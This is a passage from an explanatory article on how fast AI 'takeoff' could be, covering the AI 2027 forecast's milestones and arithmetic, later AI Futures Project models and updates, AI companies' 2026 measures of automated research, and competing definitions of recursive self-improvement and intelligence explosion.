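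The scenario's dates don't come directly from the takeoff forecast published with it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the team did the forecast fairly late, when making the fictional takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required a great deal of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise mainly explains the reasoning behind the story.

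### The milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superhuman coder partly by how much computing power it needs. A company with 1,000 researchers would have one if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30,000 AI agents, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding here includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for speed and numbers and matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one, measured in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's is worth nine times the best researcher's. The last milestone, superintelligence,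 extends a similar requirement to every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

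The scenario's takeoff therefore lasts nine months, four months less than the median forecast. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland asked for independent estimates, expected the first two steps to take longer than the simulated medians, which were under four months each. Four of them put the first step at about six and a half months, and three put the second at a year.

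### Many copies and a limited supply of chips

In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain trains a series of increasingly capable AI models and uses them as its research staff. Researchers think of a change to the algorithms, write the code for an experiment, run it on the company's chips and interpret the result. AI takes over the coding first. By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at engineering, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Each human researcher therefore comes to manage a team of AIs.

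Once the company has a superhuman AI researcher, it no longer needs people to do any of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that OpenBrain would own the equivalent of ten million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in 2027. With 5% of that computing power, it could run 200,000 copies of the model. They estimated that these copies would do the work of 50,000 researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human.

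AI 2027 measures AI's effect on research with the research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so OpenBrain makes a week and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. It reaches 3 with Agent-2. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips, which account for about half of AI progress.

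Progress has limits even at a high multiplier. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a model whose training cost halves every year with ordinary research. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after ten years, the AIs would run out after about five weeks.

### The calculation

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help or more chips, then divided that time by the multiplier. Their median estimates of the human time were 4, 19 and 95 years, 118 years in total. The multiplier is 5 at the superhuman coder, 25 at the superhuman AI researcher, 250 at the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 at superintelligence.

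With a constant multiplier of 5, the 118 years would take almost 24. The forecast is so much shorter because the multiplier keeps rising during each step. If it rises by the same percentage for every human year of work completed, from A at the start of a step to B at the end, a step of H human years takes

years = H × (1/A − 1/B) / ln(B/A).

For the first step, that is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(5), or 0.40 years.

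| Step | Human years | Multiplier | Months | Months with every multiplier halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Total | 118 | | 10.3 | 20.5 |

The second and third results match the simulated medians of 0.3 and 0.16 years. The simulated first step is also 0.3 years, a little shorter than in the table, because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher.

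The median for the whole takeoff is thirteen months rather than ten because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, and a delay in any step delays the end. Halving every multiplier would double the length of every simulated takeoff, which would raise the median to about twenty-six months and move the arrival of superintelligence from April 2028 to around May 2029.

The early multipliers affect the total most. Halving only the first, from 5 to 2.5, raises the total in the table from 10.3 to 13 months, while halving only the last adds about two weeks.

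### Where the numbers come from

The estimate for the first step is a judgment about what a superhuman coder would still lack. If the missing skills needed only new training exercises, human researchers might supply them in about two years. If those exercises took much more computing power, or if the remaining problem was scientific, the researchers might need about five years.

For the second step, Kokotajlo and Lifland made a calculation that allows for diminishing returns. They assumed that the company would have done the equivalent of 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time it could automate its median researcher. Matching its best researcher would take another 5, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far again by definition, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

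15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years, or about 19 more than 15.

If the 5 years were 10, the second step would take 60 years instead of 19. The third step uses the same method, and because the uncertain quantities are in the exponent, small disagreements about them lead to enormous differences in the estimate. The 80% range for the third step runs from 2.4 to a million human years, which explains why the forecast for superintelligence extends past 2100. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness was that it's hard to know even how to ask people about these human-only times.

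The multipliers rest on guesses and small surveys. A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways to get more out of the same chips, such as concentrating them on the best project, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. They multiplied the gains to get 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 rejected this as too high and used 25, because two calculations based on surveys gave 26 and 24. It acknowledged that the method's failure at this milestone was a reason to suspect that the first multiplier, 5, was also too high. This is a more serious problem than the very large numbers later on, because the total is most sensitive to the first multiplier.

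The jump from 25 to 250 comes mostly from a survey of eight friends of the forecasters who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that research would go about 6 times as fast if everyone at their company was as good as its best people instead of its median ones. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. The superintelligent AI researcher is two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human, which gives 3.25², or about 10. The final factor of 8 is a rough guess. The simulation treats all four multipliers as exactly known, so even its very wide ranges leave out some of the uncertainty.

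### Can better choices replace more experiments?

Some critics cited Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can't become more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. Suppose running experiments takes half their time and AI doesn't speed it up. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments.

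The reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on how much better the choices can become. In the median case, AI does 95 human years of research in the last two months of the takeoff. Human researchers would have had all 95 years to run experiments on the same chips, so the AIs would have to learn about 600 times as much from each hour of computing.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments. They argued that people differ greatly in research taste, with no sign of a limit near the top of the human range, and that the possible designs for a mind go far beyond human brains. They called part of this argument "highly speculative" and compared themselves to a caveman wading into the ocean and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore. Their survey shows only that people at AI companies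 see large differences between colleagues.

This is a version of the compute-bottleneck objection that Davidson tried to answer with his formula for labor and chips. Kokotajlo later said he wanted to study a related problem further, the limit on how quickly experiments can follow one another. Even if AI chooses experiments well, that doesn't shorten one that has to run for a month.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch objected to the feedback loop itself. Let r be the number of times research speed doubles when the total amount of research done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, as with the similar quantity in Davidson's model. Erdil and Barnett thought that, given the need for data and experiments, r was probably near or below 1. If it started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before efficiency had grown tenfold.

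Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that such estimates leave out part of the benefit of better algorithms. Researchers usually measure how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. But new algorithms also achieve things that old ones could hardly achieve with any amount of computing power. As a comparison, they said the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a good reason to think the usual estimates of r are too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

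FutureSearch questioned whether companies were trying to automate their research. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, a summary of FutureSearch's 2025 retrospective, only Anthropic was strongly focused on coding agents for its own research, while other companies prioritized consumer products. These were the companies' priorities in 2025, and priorities can change much faster than the returns to research.

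The best-known critique of the *AI 2027* forecasts, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, led to changes in the timelines model, which covers the period before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland accepted some of titotal's specific points but rejected the claim that this sort of forecasting has little value.

### The model of December 2025

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model. Its new starting point is the automated coder, an AI that can replace all of a company's human programmers without slowing the company down. This is easier to achieve than the superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. For that reason alone, a takeoff measured from the automated coder will usually look longer. The project also dropped the speed and number requirements from its definition of the superhuman AI researcher, and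 added a milestone for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The new model estimates how quickly better algorithms improve an AI's research taste, and how quickly better taste leads to better algorithms, instead of how many years humans would need. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explained that the model focuses on taste because a company can only run so many experiments, and better taste makes each one more useful. With unlimited coding labor but today's taste and chips, he said, that limit would stop research from accelerating once it was perhaps 15 times as fast.

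Two quantities determine whether taste alone can produce accelerating progress:

- M is how much research effort increases when software becomes more efficient. A tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^M.
- β is how much research a gain in efficiency requires. To make software ten times as efficient, the total research done so far has to grow by a factor of 10^β.

The r of the earlier model is then M/β. For research speed to double, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/M). That is more work than the previous doubling took, but the AIs are now working twice as fast. The ratio of one doubling time to the one before is therefore

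b = 2^(β/M) / 2 = 2^(β/M − 1).

If M is greater than β, b is below 1 and progress accelerates. In the *AI 2027* forecast, b was about 0.7. In the new model, with Lifland's median parameters, β is about 1.27 times M, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

A whole takeoff, from a multiplier of 5 to one of 2,000, requires almost nine doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, nine doublings take less than ten months when b is 0.7 and more than five years when b is 1.2.

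The model's takeoffs are shorter than the five-year figure suggests, because it includes new chips and better coding as well as taste. New chips also make very long takeoffs less likely, because they can keep progress going when better software alone would not. The value of b is very uncertain in the model. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* forecast. The rise from superhuman coder to superintelligence has a 38% chance of being as fast as the earlier median.

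In the project's revised median case, r (M/β) is about 0.8, which is closer to the view of its critics Erdil and Barnett, who had argued that r was near or below 1. The main reason for the change was a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how quickly AI has moved from median to top human performance in other fields. Lifland told AXRP that this rate was the most important quantity for judging whether a very fast takeoff would happen, and that as far as he knew nobody had published a study of it.

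Kokotajlo considered the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. He expected little evidence on takeoff speeds in 2026 and thought that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular inputs. He also doubted the model's result that takeoff is faster if AI arrives sooner, because if AI arrives late, companies will already have a vast supply of chips, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

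### The updates of 2026

The forecast dates moved considerably in 2026, but the expected length of the takeoff hardly changed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Small changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff inputs in the same update also shortened his expected takeoff slightly. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, again reported slightly shorter timelines.

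Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the expected length of a takeoff. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median dates were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at everything, three years apart. But his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter. The wait for the automated coder and the time from then until the expert-level AI each have a small chance of being extremely long, and adding them pushes the later median date back by more than the median time between the two.

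His median estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a 20% chance of more than about ten. Kokotajlo's median was about one year.

### How 2025 compared with the scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. To get the 65% figure, the project gave each category of prediction equal weight, because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. Weighting every prediction equally would give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

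The results varied a great deal:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The prediction was 85%, and the starting point was 72%.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Compared with the curve the project had originally published, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66.
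- The lead of the top American company was zero to two months, instead of OpenBrain's three to nine.

The multiplier, which matters most for takeoff, was also behind schedule, partly because the starting estimate was too high. When the AI Futures Project published the scenario, it didn't yet know of a randomized trial by the research organization METR, in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The project later lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for early 2025, so AI's help had grown over the year. The scenario has the multiplier at 1.9 by the end of 2026.

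The project also recalculated the takeoff dates using the slower pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months of progress expected between publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months. The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the project moved this to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The grades are a reasonable basis for the new starting date, but the new length of the takeoff is harder to justify. The new length assumes that AI systems doing their own research will progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, as revenue, test scores and the other measures did in 2025. But the takeoff depends mainly on r and the later multipliers, and nothing in 2025 tested those. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the takeoff remained about one year, while this method gives two.

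### Do the forecasters call this fast?

In his section of the December 2025 post, Lifland uses "fast takeoff" to mean going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year. The AI Futures Project mentions this threshold only in passing. With his inputs, the model gave such a takeoff a 26% chance. He raised this to 30% because the model leaves out some things that could speed up takeoff, such as AI that designs and produces better chips. He also raised the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%.

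The scenario's own takeoff probably counts as fast by the project's later standard. It takes nine months from an even later starting point, which is short enough that the story's slower start doesn't matter much. The original forecast's median of thirteen months does not count as fast. Kokotajlo's median of about one year is on the boundary. Lifland, the project's other main forecaster, has a median of two years, so he thinks a fast takeoff is less likely than not.

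The same post cites Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as an argument for "fast takeoff" and Christiano's essay as an argument for a slow one, without mentioning that they measured speed differently.

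## How AI companies describe and measure self-improvement in 2026

By 2023, the companies building AI had adopted the term "takeoff". In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late and that takeoff could then be slow or fast. He reported that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". By takeoff he meant the period from the first AGI to "more powerful successor systems". He didn't specify in that passage how powerful the successors have to be, or how many days or years count as slow or fast.

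Part of Altman's reasoning was that if AGI arrives late, the world may have built up a large stock of computing power that the first system can use at once, known as a compute overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two writers outside OpenAI, adds that hurrying makes sense only if time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. One reader guessed that a pause would add six months now but take three months from the takeoff, which would make it worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another thought that, for AI safety research, a month of takeoff was worth ten months now. A third objected that OpenAI couldn't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology.

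Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that Altman later came to expect a faster takeoff. "Faster" is relative to his earlier view, so it could mean one year instead of ten, or a month instead of a year.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that in 2025 Altman also wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". It says many people have in mind an event in which human-level AI leads in under a year to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but it doesn't attribute that timescale to Altman. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the commentator daveshap applies the term "fast takeoff" to a longer period, three years of very rapid progress. He says that before writing the piece he would have defined it as continued exponential progress, without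 specifying a duration.

Transformer quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". Clark uses "takeoff" to mean the period leading up to full automation, so his takeoff could be nearly over by the time the takeoff Altman described in 2023 begins.

### What "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" mean

*RSI Is the New AGI* describes how the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread quickly on social media after Anthropic published its report *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The report uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't reached this point and that reaching it wasn't inevitable. It also used the phrase "full recursive self-improvement", which suggests that there can be a partial kind.

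Two researchers at METR (2026) found that people were using the term for at least three things. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it whenever an AI's abilities feed back in any way into its own improvement. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic requires full autonomy.

A newer definition, in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), requires each system to help build another that is more efficient at making improvements, meaning that either a similar gain takes less work or the same resources bring a bigger gain. This has to keep happening from one system to the next.

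| What counts as recursive self-improvement | Must AI work without people? | Must progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to its own improvement | no | no |
| Feedback that makes growth faster than exponential (Lambert) | no | yes |
| AI that builds its successor autonomously (Anthropic) | yes | no |
| Each improvement takes less work than the last (*From Grind to Grasp*) | no | not necessarily |

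Suppose an AI builds its successor without human help, but each generation takes twice as long as the one before. This is recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition but not by Lambert's. If people remain involved at every step and each generation takes half as long as the one before, it meets Lambert's definition but not Anthropic's. The definition in *From Grind to Grasp* can give a different answer from both, because progress may speed up even when each improvement takes more work, as long as enough additional AIs share that work.

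"Intelligence explosion" is just as ambiguous. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term for AI capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by the Future of Life Institute, asked about a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely.

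Chan and colleagues would call three years of AI progress in three months an explosion, since the pace is twelve times normal. It would meet the survey's definition only if technology in general also sped up. It would not meet the economists' definition, which no finite acceleration can satisfy.

Some Google researchers use "intelligence explosion" even more broadly. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* rejects the idea that one mind will raise itself to superintelligence and argues that every earlier intelligence explosion in human history was social. By August 2026, even "singularity" could mean something already happening. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described it as the moment when machines start to accelerate their own evolution, and reported that leading AI developers thought that moment had arrived.

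### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic estimates how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude "leads", and its figure for August 2026 was 26%. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and put the share five months earlier at 1%. The ratings use Anthropic's own scale, and the company acknowledged in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made them.

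Anthropic has also reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the number of lines is little evidence of whether the code was needed. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, did better than the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous year's models. This comparison is the most relevant of these results to forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which depend on AI becoming much better at choosing experiments.

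OpenAI defined its milestone by the kind of task AI can do. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". Such a system works under human direction and does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Lermen (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted such a system by late 2026. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

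The agents' work is only partly automated. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The definition also has no requirement for speed or number of copies, unlike the definition of the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. The 2028 target gives a date but no estimate of how quickly AI would improve afterward.

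OpenAI also reported how much its researchers spend on coding agents. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the rise began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find the agents worth using, but a fourfold increase in spending doesn't mean that research is going four times as fast.

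Almost all of these figures come from the companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automating AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". New transparency laws have done little to change this, because they don't focus on indicators of automation.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 of them at no time cost. People still have to do the other 20, so the project takes 20 hours and research is five times as fast. Even an infinitely capable AI can't push the speed beyond fivefold if it does only that 80%. In general, if AI takes over a share p of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is

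1/(1 − p).

If the AI needs time for its part, the speed-up is smaller. The last column of the table assumes that the AI takes a quarter as long as a person, and that people wait for it to finish.

| Share of research time AI takes over | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time | Speed-up if AI is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.24 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.5 times |
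| 90% | 10 times | 3.1 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.5 times |

If Anthropic's 26% were a share of research time, it would make research at most 35% faster. The rise from 1% to 26% took only five months, but going from 90% to 95% would matter far more because it could double the speed. A fast early rise in the share can therefore have little effect, and much larger gains can come later, when the share seems to be leveling off.

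AI's share of the work also depends on what someone counts. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly, it saves only 40% of their total time, so research can become at most about 1.7 times as fast. AI's share can also rise with hardly any change in progress if researchers work exactly as before while AI does extra jobs that nobody would have bothered with.

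In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the low-hanging apples and may fill most of the baskets at first, but the harvest still depends on how quickly people can reach the top of the tree.

AI could raise the cap by also making the remaining work more productive, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argued about the choice of experiments. But nobody can infer the size of that gain from the share of work AI does.

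Anthropic's test for a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI does concern speed. By the simple formula, AI would have to take over at least half of all research time to pass it. Deciding how much of an acceleration is attributable to AI is difficult because progress might have sped up anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

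### Does the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, avoids the disputed term in its main question, which is whether acceleration is self-sustaining. This means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the chips for training and all other outside inputs stay fixed. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

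Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Cunningham and his colleagues assume that both tripled every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch derives from many benchmarks. Their estimate for the last quantity is 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The condition is then

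1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15.

For AI to keep up the pace of progress without more people or chips, each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency produces AI that roughly doubles research effort, which is the increase needed for efficiency to double again at the same pace.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5 times. To meet the condition, the engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive.

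Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since the engineers estimated it themselves and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. Making people more productive also raises total research effort less than it seems to, because research needs computing power as well as labor. But an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest points, because newer models have probably helped research much more than older ones did.

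The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 15% threshold is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites a newer estimate, by Epoch's Anson Ho, of tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI, for example, reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without better data, the calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration.

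Even if acceleration became self-sustaining, it might not last. If a training process has two parts that each account for half its cost, and AI can improve only one, the total cost can't fall by more than half, however good the AI becomes. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which the paper calls a growth spurt. This could happen if AI is good at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but poor at inventing new architectures. AI research might also accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changed, because the skills that improve algorithms may not be the ones most businesses need.

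Cunningham and his METR colleague Parker Whitfill still thought nobody could rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an earlier METR study, from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the outside technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. These scores are a useful check on the companies' other figures, because a system could do a growing share of routine work without getting better at the research tasks that limit progress. Flat scores don't rule out a feedback loop, however, because a test of a single system doesn't measure how fast a whole company improves its algorithms.

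In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic might already be driving an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend, especially on tasks in which AI acts on its own. But it was only one model, and the improvement might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

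### The warning of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues attracted attention mainly because of its authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* points out that they wrote it in their own names, so it doesn't commit their employers to its views.

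Their definition, years of progress in months or less, covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months would fit, at about twice the normal pace, and so would ten years in one month, at 120 times the normal pace. The definition also depends on which pace counts as normal. If AI has already sped up progress, an observer who uses the current pace as the baseline will report a smaller acceleration than one who uses the pace of a few years ago.

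The argument for such an acceleration is that only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research, while AI could add the equivalent of millions more. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that the authors think a single company's existing computing power would be enough to do this once AI reaches expert level. They think the explosion hasn't begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. According to Diario TI, they describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect.

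That is close to what Cunningham and his colleagues concluded, although the tone is more urgent. The paper's evidence of rapid automation includes Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26%, which by itself implies only a modest increase in speed. The argument from the number of AI researchers is stronger, but it depends on whether experiments and training can keep up with them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics are more skeptical of explosive growth than people at AI companies are. The companies' researchers know more about their own systems but also have more reason to believe in what their employers are building.

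Chan and colleagues want governments to put auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much work is automated, how fast progress is and how the companies divide their research spending. They also suggest limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had suggested something similar in *Governance of Superintelligence*, where they wrote that companies could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

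Regulators couldn't enforce such a limit with the measures companies now emphasize. A company could speed up by buying more chips while AI's share of the work stayed constant, or AI's share could rise with little effect on the company's pace. Cunningham and his colleagues asked companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how much they spend on researchers, data, experiments and running AI for research. They found no public data on the last kind of spending, which matters most for judging how much AI contributes.

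## What the old and new claims share, and where they differ

To see how much of the disagreement comes from measurement, suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at month 0. A superhuman coder arrives at month 24, AGI at month 30 and superintelligence at month 36. World output grows by 3% a year until month 42, then doubles within a year.

| Formulation | What it measures | Result | Is that fast? |
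|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | one system's rise from about human level to far above it | 6 months | no, he meant weeks or hours |
| Bostrom | human level to strong superintelligence | about 6 months | no, it is moderate |
| Christiano | whether output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | it doesn't | yes |
| Davidson | AI's ability, from 20% to 100% of tasks | 30 months | he gave years instead of a label |
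| AI 2027 | superhuman coder to superintelligence | 12 months | just outside the project's later limit |
| Chan and colleagues | AI progress compared with its normal pace | unknown | impossible to tell |

Bostrom's figure would be somewhat longer, because his starting point is lower than AGI and his end point is higher than superintelligence as usually defined. The AI Futures Project later limited a fast takeoff to less than a year from the automated coder, which is easier to build than the superhuman coder, so the example narrowly misses that limit. Applying Chan and colleagues' definition requires knowing how many ordinary years of progress lie between the milestones.

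By Christiano's test the takeoff is fast, since output grows by less than 13% in the four years before month 42. For it to count as slow, output would have to grow by about 21% a year from month 0. Economists couldn't confirm the result until month 54, a year and a half after superintelligence.

Changing one event affects only some rows. If superintelligence followed AGI after three days instead of six months, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast and Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" would be right. The takeoff would shorten to six months by AI 2027's measure but still last 30 months by Davidson's. If output grew by 21% a year from month 0, only Christiano's verdict would change.

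### Why the meaning drifted

Part of the change in meaning comes from measuring takeoff from an earlier starting point. In the example, measuring from the superhuman coder instead of AGI doubles the length of the takeoff, although the events are the same. Forecasters had a reason to choose an earlier start. Older writers often treated human-level AI as a single event, but developers have since built systems that do things most people thought would require AGI, while failing at things most people find easy. One LessWrong commenter concluded that takeoff had already begun, under conditions quite different from those people used to model.

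The term "AGI" has also come to cover less capable systems. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a milder version of it. The milder version arrives sooner, which makes the period from "AGI" to radical superintelligence look longer. In the example, someone who called the month-12 system an AGI would report a two-year takeoff instead of a six-month one.

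The measure of takeoff speed also changed, which had the opposite effect, because Christiano's test counts some takeoffs as fast that Bostrom would call moderate. Even specialists confuse these measures. Cotra lists economic output as the central measure in Davidson's report, but Davidson's main forecast is about how many tasks AI can do, and he used economic value only to weight the tasks.

The meaning of "fast takeoff" has changed partly because different people now use the term. Many who now predict a fast takeoff, including staff at AI companies, never predicted one lasting hours, so they haven't changed their minds. Accounts of the old claim, known as FOOM, also disagree about its speed. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique, gives it "only days or hours". The more sympathetic *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, allows days, weeks or perhaps months.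 The forecasts of 2025 therefore look like a much bigger retreat from the critique's version of FOOM than from Byrnes's.

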